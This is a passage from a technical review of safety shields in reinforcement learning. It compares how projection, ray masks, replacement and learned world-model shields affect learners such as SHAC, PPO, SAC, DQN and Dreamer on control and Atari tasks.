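### Learners that differentiate through a simulator

The learners described so far estimate the effect of an action from experience. Some simulators can calculate it directly because every step of their physics has a derivative. Short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC) uses such a simulator. It backpropagates derivatives of the reward through several simulated steps to the policy's parameters, and a critic estimates the reward after those steps.

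If a shield lies between the policy and the simulator, SHAC must differentiate through it too, so a projection can block the gradient. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) compares projection with a ray mask. A ray mask shrinks the whole range of possible actions towards the centre of the safe set until the range fits inside, rather than removing options from a list as its name suggests.

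Suppose the actor can propose anything from −2 to 2 and the safe actions are those up to 1. The centre of the safe set is −0.5. The ray mask shrinks the distance from −0.5 to 2, which is 2.5, to the distance from −0.5 to 1, which is 1.5. It therefore multiplies distances on this side by 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, so a proposal of 1.4 becomes

−0.5 + 0.6 × (1.4 + 0.5) = 0.64

The derivative is 0.6 instead of 0, so the actor still receives a signal. However, the ray mask also changes safe proposals. A proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.1, and the actor has to propose about 1.17 to get 0.5.

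Walter and colleagues tested both shields with SHAC, PPO and SAC, using ten training runs for each combination. SHAC differentiated through the shield. For PPO and SAC, the shield was part of the environment, and they received no penalty for corrections. The table shows average returns, leaving out the few runs that never converged:

| Task | Shield | SHAC | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | None | −8 | −596 | −14 |
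| Pendulum | Projection | −8 | −10 | −1,083 |
| Pendulum | Ray mask | −8 | −12 | −424 |
| Quadrotor | None | −157 | −1,710 | −1,046 |
| Quadrotor | Projection | −333 | −402 | −338 |
| Quadrotor | Ray mask | −251 | −379 | −377 |
| Home energy | None | −114,164 | −2,739 | −5,225 |
| Home energy | Projection | −89,167 | −2,293 | −150,179 |
| Home energy | Ray mask | −8,793 | −339,006 | −1,843 |

On the pendulum, the same projection greatly improved PPO's performance but made SAC's much worse. It probably helped PPO because the safe states surround the balanced position, so the shield kept the learner near the states with the highest reward. On the home-energy task, the ray mask gave SAC its best result and PPO by far its worst. Good results with one learner therefore don't reliably predict how another will do with the same shield.

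On the pendulum, SAC came close to the best return early on and then got worse, while its critic's error kept growing. Walter and colleagues attribute this failure to SAC's reliance on the probability of the action it chose, since the shield may have executed a different one. That cannot fully explain the failure, because SAC improved with the same shields on the quadrotor. The obvious next test is to penalize corrections on the pendulum, as on cart-pole.

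For SHAC, two of ten pendulum runs with projection never converged, compared with one of ten without a shield and none with the ray mask. There are too few runs to prove much, but the pendulum's action is one-dimensional, so projection can remove the entire signal. When Walter and colleagues added the equivalent of a per-sample loss, one run still got stuck. On the quadrotor, the addition restored SHAC's performance with projection to roughly the level of training without a shield.

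They also tried passing the signal through the ray mask one-for-one. This closed the gap on the quadrotor, where the best action is usually safe, but 10–20% of runs got stuck on each task. Cinun and Hu's one-for-one approximation did much more harm, but it replaced the derivative of a projection rather than of the ray mask, and their robot often had to act close to obstacles.

The shields slowed training considerably, even for learners that did not differentiate through them. On the pendulum, projection made training 4.5 to 5.1 times slower than without a shield, and the ray mask made it 7.5 to 9.9 times slower. The ray mask would need much less computation if the safe set and its centre were known in advance, but here the shield had to compute them from the safe states at every step.

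## Controlled comparisons of several learning algorithms under one shield

On the home-energy task that Walter and colleagues used, the same shield gave SAC its best result and PPO its worst. To detect such a reversal, researchers need to train every learner with every shield on the same tasks, rather than pair each shield with a single learner.

### Five learners and one safe set

Krasowski and colleagues ran such a comparison on two small control tasks. In one, a motor balances a pendulum. In the other, a simulated quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They computed one set of safe states for each task and built every shield from it, so the shields differ only in how they deal with an unsafe action.

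The learners were TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with a few discrete actions. Each combination had ten training runs, each lasting 60,000 steps on the pendulum or 200,000 on the quadrotor.

Krasowski and colleagues tried random replacement, replacement by a fail-safe controller, projection and masking. Nobody had proposed a mask for continuous actions before, so they devised one that shrinks the range of actions to fit inside the safe range. The two ranges must have the same centre, which can exclude many safe actions. For example, the vehicle from the first section could change its speed by anything from −1 to +1, and in one state the safe changes ran from −1 to +0.5. This mask would leave only −0.5 to +0.5, which rules out hard braking even though it is safe.

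No shielded agent broke the safety rule, whichever learner it used. When Krasowski and colleagues averaged the training curves over all five learners, random replacement earned the most reward, and they report replacement as the best approach. The averages don't show some large differences between learners. The table gives the rewards of trained agents on the quadrotor when the learning tuple held the proposed action and interventions carried no penalty. Values closer to zero are better.

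| Learner | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| Average of the four | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Masking was the best of the three shields for TD3 and the worst for DQN and continuous PPO. Random replacement was the best for DQN and discrete PPO, and it beat projection for SAC (−0.15 against −0.20). For continuous PPO, random replacement did worse than projection, and the fail-safe controller did better than both, at −0.27. For discrete PPO, the fail-safe controller scored −0.34, far behind random replacement.

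Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. With TD3, masking leads replacement by 0.03, about one standard deviation, and the standard deviations for PPO and masked DQN reach 0.16. The change in masking's rank between learners is harder to attribute to chance, at least between TD3 and continuous PPO. With continuous PPO, masking trails the fail-safe controller by 0.16.

The same results don't reliably show how much a shield helps compared with no shield. The unshielded TD3, SAC and continuous PPO agents scored between −0.86 and −0.90, with violation rates of about 95%, which would make every shield look like a huge improvement. But in the training curves, unshielded TD3 learned faster than any other unshielded agent, and the paper treats it as notable when a shielded version beats the unshielded average. The scores are hard to reconcile with the training curves unless the agents faced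 different conditions after training. Unshielded discrete PPO, by contrast, scored −0.11 with no violations in the final test, slightly better than with any shield in the table.

### Proposed or executed actions in the record

Krasowski and colleagues also varied the learning tuple, and here the difference between learners is much clearer. The next table covers random replacement on the quadrotor, with the trained agent's intervention rate in brackets.

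| Learner | Proposed action recorded | Executed action recorded | Proposed action with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.06 (0%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.11 (0%) |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.28 (10%) |

The middle column is close to a direct test of the 2019 claim because it uses the same combination as Zhang and colleagues' safety rules. The combination works well with DQN, which they used, and with TD3 and SAC. It fails with PPO, where the trained policy proposes an unsafe action on more than 80% of steps. The shield blocks all of these actions, so the quadrotor stays safe, but the policy learns very little about flying it.

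Policy gradient theory predicts roughly this result when a learner treats actions it did not choose as its own. The theory also predicts the remedy for discrete PPO, where recording the proposed action brings the reward back to −0.13. Continuous PPO gains much less from that change and reaches −0.28 only with the penalty as well.

From the averaged training curves, Krasowski and colleagues concluded that recording the executed action helps under projection and hurts under replacement. But the results for trained agents suggest that the learner matters more than the type of shield. With projection, recording the executed action slightly improved TD3 (from −0.25 to −0.21), DQN (−0.09 to −0.06) and SAC (−0.20 to −0.19), but both versions of PPO fell to −0.44. The pendulum results fit this too. Almost every combination ended between −0.06 and −0.15, and the clear failures were the two versions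 of PPO with projection and executed actions, at −1.14 and −0.52. Krasowski and colleagues also recommend keeping executed actions only for off-policy learners.

They also recommend penalising interventions, and found that a simple constant penalty was enough. The penalty did not help every learner, as TD3 and DQN did very slightly worse with it under random replacement, and continuous PPO did slightly worse with it under projection. But it made the choice of shield depend less on the learner. When both shields used a penalty, random replacement beat projection with four of the five learners and trailed by 0.01 with DQN.

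Projection also needed a fallback, because small numerical errors sometimes left the program unable to find any safe action to project onto. Random replacement requires a way to sample from the safe set, while a fail-safe controller only has to supply one action. Which kind of replacement works better probably also depends on the task. Krasowski and colleagues mention a 2023 study of energy management by Ceusters and colleagues in which the fail-safe version did better.

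### TD3 and SAC under the same action limits

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compares nine versions of TD3 and four of SAC on tasks with a simulated robot arm and three simulated walking or hopping robots. The robots' actions were subject to limits such as a cap on the motors' total power. Each version had ten training runs per task.

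These limits are simpler than a shield's safe action set because they restrict only the current action and don't require predicting what happens next, so a robot that respects its power limit can still fall over. But the learner faces the same difficulty as it does behind a shield, because the robot may take a different action from the one the learner proposed.

Kasaura and colleagues tested four methods with both learners, which makes this part of the study a true cross. In two of them, the learner records its proposals and the environment projects them, with or without a penalty. The other two put the correction inside the policy. One, called α-projection, pulls an excessive action straight towards the centre of the permitted set and stops at the boundary. The other, radial squashing, resembles the ray mask that Walter and colleagues tested later, and pulls every action towards the centre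 by an amount that depends on its distance:

executed action = c + tanh(|a − c| / |b − c|) · (b − c)

Here a is the proposal, c is the centre, and b is the point where the line from c through a crosses the boundary. If the permitted actions run from −2 to 1, the centre is −0.5. If the actor then proposes 1.4, the proposal is 1.9 from the centre and the boundary is 1.5 from it. Since tanh(1.9/1.5) is about 0.85, the executed action is −0.5 + 0.85 × 1.5, or about 0.78. Under α-projection it would be 1. In one dimension α-projection is the same as ordinary projection, so it gives the actor no signal. With several motors it usually does, because proposals in different directions from the centre end at different points.

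The table shows average returns for four of the tasks, where higher is better:

| Task and limit | TD3, penalised proposals | TD3, α-projection | TD3, radial squashing | SAC, penalised proposals | SAC, α-projection | SAC, radial squashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, torque limit that varies with the joint angle | 18.5 | 18.3 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 14.9 | −2.3 |
| Half-cheetah, power | 8,475 | 9,165 | 8,736 | 9,973 | 9,646 | 7,904 |
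| Hopper, power and torque | 3,261 | 3,260 | 3,251 | 2,992 | 2,867 | 3,300 |
| Walker, power and torque | 4,102 | 3,377 | 3,467 | 4,127 | 4,105 | 3,961 |

Radial squashing worked with TD3 on the arm but failed completely with SAC. On the hopper, it gave SAC its highest return. On the walker, α-projection was the weakest of the three methods with TD3 but almost matched the best with SAC. TD3 and SAC are both off-policy actor-critic algorithms, so changing the learner can change how the methods rank even within one family.

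Both corrections complicate SAC's bonus for randomness, but Kasaura and colleagues worked out the necessary formulas, so the failure on the arm isn't simply the result of omitting them. They leave the cause of the failure for future work.

They also ran a version of TD3 in which the critic trains on executed actions while the actor ignores the projection, which is the mismatch that rule-interposing learning would create. Earlier studies had used this version as a baseline. On the arm with a circular torque limit, it returned −4.7, compared with 17.8 when the critic trained on proposed actions. On the walker with limits on power and torque, it returned 856 instead of 3,959. Under looser limits on the arm, the two versions did about equally well.

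Recording executed actions did no harm to TD3 on the quadrotor, but it may on other tasks. If the learner rarely proposes actions that break a limit, the records of proposed and executed actions are nearly the same, so the mismatch matters mainly under strict limits.

Penalising proposals was one of the more dependable methods for both learners, and it takes little computation because the program projects an action only when the robot acts, not during every update. But with SAC on the arm under the tightest power limit, adding the penalty reduced the return from 18.8 to 15.8.

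### Five learners with incomplete information

Carr and colleagues tested shields that work by masking. Their six grid tasks are hard because the agent sees only part of the situation and most rewards come at the end. In one task, Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of hidden traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move will take it. In others, it must evade or intercept another robot that it can see only at close range.

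Carr and colleagues trained REINFORCE, PPO, a discrete version of SAC, DQN, and double DQN (DDQN), a variant that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values. On the interception task, all five did better with a shield than without one. But DQN and DDQN still had difficulty reaching the best policy, which is surprising if shields suit Q-learning best. Carr and colleagues suggest that these two learners had too little data to learn to use the extra input, a list of every state the agent might be in.

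The differences between learners may also have other causes, because the training conditions were unequal. REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes, each up to 100 steps long in most tasks, while the others trained for 100,000 steps in total, or as few as 1,000 full-length episodes. SAC had a memory for past observations, but the DQN agents in this comparison did not. The settings also list no activation function for the DQN network. If its hidden layer had none, the network could represent only linear relationships between its input and its value estimates. All five learners used a learning rate of 0.03, which is high for deep reinforcement learning. Carr and colleagues mostly used default settings and write that tuning every agent for every task was beyond the scope of the work. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a mask can help several learners, but only weak evidence about which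 of them it helps most.

One example from Obstacle does show how a shield can make up for a fault in DQN. At one point the agent might be in any of several cells, and moving south is good from some of them and dangerous from others. DQN estimated the value of moving south at 784, higher than for any other move. When the agent's possible positions included only the dangerous cells, the estimate was −456. The network had partly learned about the danger but gave it too little weight when the agent's position was uncertain. The shield would have blocked the move, but without it the agent went south twice and hit a trap, losing 1,000 points.

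A shield also gives the agent information about where it is, so Carr and colleagues checked whether that information alone explained the benefit. They gave an unshielded agent the plain observation, the list of possible states and the shield's list of allowed actions as input. A shielded agent that received only the plain observation still did far better on Obstacle, because the shield kept it from failing early. An agent moving at random in that maze crashes after about 12 steps on average, while the same agent with a shield reaches the exit after about 47 and so discovers the reward.

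The size of the benefit varied with the task:

- In Evade, where the agent has to slip past a faster robot, a shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the exit from about 1% to 8%, which is still low. REINFORCE gained very little, since the shield rarely had to block anything and most of the actions it did block were only slightly risky.
- In Refuel, where a rover must not run out of energy, unshielded agents did better when episodes were very short. They took the risk and often reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shield sent the rover back to recharge.
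- When the agent could see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in every task, with or without a shield.

That last result suggests that shields speed up learning in studies partly because the chosen tasks are difficult. If a learner would soon find the reward without one, a shield adds less beyond safety.

### What happens when the shield goes away

When Carr and colleagues removed the shield from REINFORCE agents after 1,000 episodes, the agents kept much of their reward, but how safe they stayed depended on the method of removal. An agent can break the safety rule at most once per episode. Averaged over the six tasks, the violations were:

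| Shield | During 5,000 training episodes | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield was on for the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations must have happened in the remaining 4,000. The agents failed in about 47% of those episodes, compared with 63% for agents that never had a shield. They had learned good routes but little about the actions the shield had blocked, as expected with a mask.

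Gradual removal works much better, probably because the agent meets a few of the dangers while it is still succeeding most of the time. The two methods differ far more in violations than their difference in reward would suggest. This result is also encouraging for the fading overrides of rule-interposing learning, at least if the rules fade over the whole of training and the learner records the right action. One version of the paper describes the gradual method differently, as a shrinking penalty for forbidden actions, which matters for anyone repeating the experiment.

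Even gradual removal led to 27 failures during training and a few afterwards. That may be acceptable in a game, or where the shield was too strict, but it gives up the safety guarantee. Carr and colleagues also removed shields from DQN agents, but they give these violation counts only for REINFORCE. A DQN agent could react differently, because it may greatly overestimate the value of actions it has never tried and would then choose them once the shield is gone.

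### A shield that learns alongside the agent

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build a shield without a prior model of the environment. Their program stores every sequence of actions the agent has tried, together with the results, as a branching tree. It then merges points in the tree from which the same actions have had the same results. For example, if driving straight on from one point led to a wall, the shield blocks that action at every point merged with it, including those where the agent has not tried it.

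Merging points too readily would block many safe actions early in training, when there is little evidence that two situations differ. The program therefore merges two points only if they share a long enough run of matching results, and it allows any action for which it has no information. As a result, the agent has to make some mistakes before the shield can prevent others. The shield guarantees safety only once the learned model covers everything the real system can do.

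In seven tasks, with 30 training runs each, agents with this shield had fewer episodes with undesired behaviour than agents with no shield or with an earlier kind of learned shield. The number fell by about 77% in a car-racing game, but only from 6,996 to 5,623 in a grid world with another moving robot.

Waga and colleagues wrote that they used two learning algorithms to demonstrate that the method "is independent of the RL algorithm". But they used PPO for six of the tasks and DQN for the seventh, a car that drives around a block. No task has results for both. The effect of the shield on the trained agents already varied widely among the six PPO tasks:

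| Task | Learner | Reward without a shield | Reward with the learned shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | PPO | 918.9 | 921.8 |
| Grid world | PPO | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Cliff walk | PPO | −69.1 | −65.9 |
| Taxi | PPO | −147.6 | −92.9 |
| Sidewalk robot | PPO | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Car racing | PPO | 375.5 | 622.1 |
| Self-driving car | DQN | 28.8 | 29.8 |

With so much variation between tasks, the small gain in the last row could reflect DQN, the task, or the different software library that Waga and colleagues used for DQN. Differences in computing time could have the same causes. The self-driving car had the largest increase, from 14 minutes to almost three hours, but we can't tell from this design whether DQN contributed to it. All seven tasks had discrete actions, so both learners could in principle have run on all of them.

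The results show that the program can be connected to either learner without changes to the method, but not that it works equally well with both. There is reason to doubt that it does, because this shield, like Brorholt and colleagues', depends on what the agent does. If a learner settles early on a few routes, the shield may lack information about everything else.

### Where small tasks and averages limit the evidence

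The model-based shields of Krasowski and Carr prevented all violations, which is the most consistent finding. It is also the least surprising, because the induction argument guarantees this result for any learner if the model is correct, and the researchers knew the model in these simulations. The experiments mainly confirm that the programs satisfy the assumptions of the proofs.

There is no equivalent proof for learning, and the tasks are small. The pendulum's state has two numbers and the quadrotor's has six. Carr and colleagues' tasks have between 37 and 5,976 states, and computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. Kasaura and colleagues' robots have at most six motors. Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results probably carry over to real systems, because engineers often describe a complicated machine with a simple model that allows for disturbances. That argument is reasonable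 for the shield, which can work with the simple model. But the learner still has to control the real machine, perhaps from camera images, and its network may respond to overrides quite differently at that scale. Two of Waga and colleagues' tasks used images as input, both with PPO.

Averaging over learners can also hide which shield works best for a particular learner. Someone training continuous PPO on the quadrotor who followed the overall ranking would choose random replacement, which scored −0.39 without a penalty, even though a fail-safe controller scored −0.27. An average is useful to someone who has not yet chosen a learner, but it cannot show that a shield transfers, because it removes the differences between learners.

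Choosing which version of an agent to test can also hide failures. Kasaura et al. and Waga et al. both tested the best version of each agent from training, not the last, so an agent that improved and then collapsed would be scored at its peak. SAC collapsed this way behind a projection in Walter et al.'s pendulum experiment, so the problem does occur with shielded learners.

Kasaura and colleagues used learning rates and network sizes that other people had tuned for TD3 and SAC without any limits on their actions. A shield may well change which settings are best, so it is risky to conclude that one learner suits shields better than another. It is safer to compare shields using the same learner and settings, then see whether their ranking stays the same with a different learner. In both of the crossed studies here, the ranking often changed.

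## Shields for Atari agents and shields built on learned world models

The controlled comparisons used tasks small enough for a computer to work out the safe states in advance. Even a simple video game is far too large for that. An Atari 2600 console's 128 bytes of memory can hold about 10³⁰⁸ combinations of values, and nobody has a list of those that occur in play. Researchers who shield Atari agents therefore look ahead from the current state instead of working backwards from every failure.

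### How safely trained agents play

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) first tested agents without a shield. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some are general, such as never losing a life, while others apply to only one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*. A few are very demanding, such as a *Bowling* property that counts anything short of a strike as a violation. A program detects violations from the life counter, the score or the colours of particular pixels.

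Other researchers had trained the agents with five algorithms. DQN and its descendants Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow are value-based, while A3C is an actor-critic method. Some algorithms had more than one implementation, so there were seven agents and 301 combinations of agent and property. Each agent played from 30 different starting states and satisfied a property only if it did not break it in any of the 30 runs.

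The agents passed 72 of the 301 tests. Of the 43 properties, 24 were violated by every agent and only 4 were safe with every agent. IQN had the most safe runs, followed by A3C and then Ape-X, so there was no clear divide between value-based and actor-critic learning.

Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (correlation 0.69), but they still violated some safety properties that were easy to satisfy. Every agent let the gun overheat in *Assault*, although pausing fire for a moment would have prevented it. Three of the four properties that all agents satisfied were necessary to reach even 10% of a human's score, so the agents had apparently learned to be safe where scoring points required it.

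In most of Giacobbe and colleagues' tests, the agent satisfied the property in either all 30 runs or none. Their results don't support their conclusion that violations are relatively rare.

### Looking ahead in the emulator

Their shield uses the emulator, the program that imitates the console, to try out moves before the agent makes them. It allows an action if at least one sequence of later moves keeps the property true for a fixed number of steps, called the look-ahead. It then picks the allowed action the agent ranks highest. One safe sequence is enough because the game is deterministic once started, so the agent could repeat the same moves in the actual game. If no action has a safe continuation, the shield allows the agent's original choice.

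This last rule matters because a short look-ahead can let the agent enter a state where it can no longer avoid a crash. The vehicle from the first section, at speed 3 with 8 free cells, crashes on the third step if it accelerates. A two-step look-ahead allows the acceleration because it finds a safe two-step sequence, accelerating and then braking. One step later, it detects the crash, but the vehicle can no longer avoid it. A three-step look-ahead would have blocked the acceleration.

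In the worst case, the computation a shield needs grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead. With 18 possible actions, there are up to 18³ = 5,832 sequences of three moves and about 1.9 million sequences of five. The shield usually avoids most of this computation by simulating the agent's own choices first and trying alternatives only if these lead to a violation. It also keeps a record of unsafe sequences from one step to the next.

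Giacobbe and colleagues added the shield to trained DQN and IQN agents, with no further training. A look-ahead of three steps was enough to fix all the properties they classed as simple. The shield also fixed some harder ones that the agents already satisfied in most runs. But even with a look-ahead of five steps, 26 of the 43 properties for DQN and 21 for IQN had no safe runs, with or without the shield. In *Bowling*, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the bad throw, which is too late for the look-ahead to detect.

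The shielded agents scored only slightly more on average, which may explain why training for reward had not removed the violations.

The experiment is good evidence that a shield can make a policy safer even when the policy was trained without it. The shield needs only the agent's ranking of actions, which A3C's action probabilities would also provide. However, the paper reports shielding results only for DQN and IQN, which are both value-based, so its evidence does not fully support the claim that shielding improves the safety of all agents.

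The shield also needs an exact copy of the environment that it can run ahead and then reset, which few real systems have. Atari games become harder to predict under a common setting that repeats the previous action 25% of the time, whatever the agent chooses.

### Replacing the emulator with a learned model

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what an environment will do next. It compresses the screen and recent history into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how this state changes after each action. Dreamer, a family of learning algorithms, trains its policy entirely on sequences generated by such a model. The policy learns through REINFORCE updates with a critic, so shielding Dreamer means applying a shield to a learning method very different from Q-learning.

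Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, used the world model for shielding as well. They developed the method further in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which calls it AMBS. The world model learns to predict a cost whenever the agent breaks a rule, and a second policy learns to keep this cost low. Before each real action, the shield does the following:

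1. It imagines 512 futures that begin with the proposed action and continue for 15 steps under the learned policy.
2. It adds up the predicted costs in each future. Safety critics, networks that estimate later costs, extend the check to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.
3. If at least 99% of the futures look safe, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise the second policy chooses.

AMBS makes each decision from the screen, unlike the shield in Alshiekh and colleagues' *Seaquest* experiment. It needs simulator information only to label its training data.

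Dreamer also avoids the drift that affected PPO when PPO recorded executed actions. Dreamer stores the executed actions in a memory that trains the world model, which can learn from an action whether it came from the policy or the shield. The policy then trains on imagined sequences without a shield, so its updates always use actions it chose.

The next table compares DreamerV3 with and without AMBS, after 10 million steps in each game:

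| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, AMBS | Best score, no shield | Best score, AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21% and 97%, but thousands remained. In *Enduro*, a racing game, replacing DreamerV3 with another learner reduced violations more than adding the shield did. Unshielded Rainbow had 108,000 violations and unshielded IQN had 129,012, both fewer than shielded DreamerV3.

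The scores are less reliable, because each is the best single episode from one training run. The thirtyfold gain in *Seaquest* looks particularly doubtful. In the first paper, which used DreamerV2, shielding lowered the best *Seaquest* score from 11,400 to 7,040.

*RECREG* later repeated the comparison on *Seaquest* with five training runs and a similar rule. AMBS reduced the violation rate by only 21%, and DreamerV3's average return was 2,350 with AMBS and 2,440 without a shield. Following this rule is largely a matter of playing well, so the unshielded agent already rarely broke it. A second rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. AMBS reduced violations of that rule by 89% with almost no change in return.

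### When safety costs reward

In many Atari games, an agent that breaks a safety rule also loses points or lives. But in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, the fastest route to a goal may cross a hazard.

When Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, applied AMBS to these tasks, returns varied widely. They suggest that the learned policy and the backup policy conflicted. The learned policy heads for the goal through a hazard, the backup policy brakes, and the learned policy heads for the hazard again. The disadvantage of training on imagined sequences without the shield is that the policy never experiences these interruptions, so training gives it no incentive to avoid them.

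Their simplest remedy subtracts predicted costs from the return in the policy gradient:

policy gradient = average of [∇ log π(action) × (return − α × cost)]

The weight α sets the size of the policy's penalty for violations. On the easiest task, agents with both AMBS and this penalty had 9,354 violations over a million frames, compared with 24,996 for agents with an automatically adjusted penalty but no shield. The shielded agents' return was slightly lower, at 17.3 against 19.2. When training continued to 10 million frames, the simple penalty became unstable, while two more elaborate versions remained stable. One of these gives less weight to rewards from imagined sequences that break the rule.

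*RECREG* checks whether the backup policy could still keep the agent safe after the proposed action, whereas AMBS checks whether the learned policy would stay safe if it kept control. *RECREG* can therefore let the learned policy continue for longer. On the first *Seaquest* rule, this raised the average return to 3,140, with slightly more violations than AMBS.

In Safety Gym, the two shields performed almost identically. The table gives averages over five training runs with camera images as input, and the violation rate is the share of steps that break the rule:

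| Task | Return: no shield | Return: AMBS | Return: *RECREG* | Violation rate: no shield | Violation rate: AMBS | Violation rate: *RECREG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point vehicle, easier course | 22.2 | 16.7 | 17.3 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Point vehicle, harder course | 20.6 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 18.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Car | 17.4 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

AMBS removed about 93% of violations on each task but reduced the return by 25% to 69%. An adjustable penalty without a shield kept more of the return but left more violations. Some loss is unavoidable if the highest-return routes are unsafe, but we cannot tell how much of the loss comes from poor learning without knowing the best return a safe agent could achieve.

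Both shields also roughly doubled Dreamer's training time. This increase is small compared with the time an exhaustive search in the emulator would take, so the shields can run throughout training.

### What happens to the guarantee

An exact model supports the induction argument from the theory section. A learned model supports only a conditional estimate. AMBS tries to ensure that the chance of a violation within the next n steps is at most 10%. Let ε be the allowed error in its estimate of that chance, and δ the probability of a larger error. The proof then requires the number of imagined futures m to satisfy

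m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

With ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.1, the bound requires about 740 futures, more than the 512 used in the experiments. The shortfall isn't serious, because only overestimates of safety are dangerous, and a one-sided version of the bound gives 87% confidence with 512 futures.

The condition on the world model is much harder to meet. In every state, the predicted probability of any event at the next step must be within ε/n of the truth. With n = 30, the error can be no more than 0.3 percentage points. Dreamer's training reduces this kind of error, but not necessarily by enough. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may need to hold only in states relevant to safety. They also note that few guarantees hold early in training, before the model, the critics and the backup policy have learned.

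Even with a perfect model, a 10% limit on each 30-step check does not limit the risk over a whole game, for the reason Heck and colleagues gave with their three-stage example. *RECREG* has a theorem for whole runs, but its risk allowances, like those in the theory section, must add up to no more than the overall limit. The experiments with Dreamer allowed a risk of 0.01 at every step. *Seaquest* episodes can last 27,000 steps, so the allowances can add up to 270, while any meaningful limit must be below 1. The theorem gives no useful bound for those runs, however accurate the model. *RECREG* acknowledges that choosing the allowances freely gives up the formal guarantee.

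Newer work uses learned models to shield other kinds of policy. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shields a policy that adapts to its recent experience without changing its parameters. The policy and the shield share a latent state, and several cost critics evaluate each proposed action. All these parts stay fixed after training, so the shield has to remain accurate as the policy's behaviour changes.

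*JEPA-Shield* (2026) shields a diffusion planner, which starts with a random sequence of actions and gradually removes the noise. The shield's world model learns from recorded images and actions, and a decoder identifies unsafe areas from parts of the image. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, 2025) presents a related shield for robots, and *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tests one on a real humanoid.

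### Shields as short programs

For simpler systems, a shield can be a few lines of code. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, give an example for a quadcopter with tilt angle η and angular velocity ω. The program first calculates a safe command:

κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the program sends κ to the motors instead. With η = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, κ is about −0.23, so the program allows a command of 0.3 but replaces a command of 0.5 with κ.

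Their method, Aegis, builds such a program in two stages. It first fits a linear model to the system and calculates the starting states from which a simple linear controller would keep the system safe forever. If this set leaves out any permitted starting states, Aegis adjusts the controller and tries again. It then runs the network and controller together to find a threshold (0.59 in the example) that prevents violations with few unnecessary interventions.

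Shi and colleagues tested Aegis on eight simulated control systems, including pendulums, cars and a quadcopter. The policies were trained with DDPG, the actor-critic algorithm used in the hybrid-car studies. An average of 7.9% of episodes were unsafe without a shield, but none of 1,000 episodes on any system was unsafe with Aegis.

An earlier method, VRL, also prevented every violation, but it has to evaluate a long polynomial at each step. The average costs of the two were:

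| Shield | Added running time | Added memory | Interventions in 1,000 episodes | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRL | 2.76 s | 3.34 MB | 473 | 337 s |
| Aegis | 1.28 s | 0.85 MB | 313 | 112 s |

Each episode had 5,000 steps, so Aegis intervened about once in 16,000 steps, or less than once every three episodes. Yet the systems took longer to settle into a steady state, 23.6 steps on average instead of 13.3. Such rare interventions seem unlikely to cause such a large delay, unless the settling tests used more difficult starting states.

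These programs need much less computation than simulating 512 futures at each step, but they rely on a linear model of a system with at most seven inputs, so they could not take an Atari screen as input. The size of the policy network is less of a problem, as Aegis took little longer to build shields for the largest networks than for the smallest.

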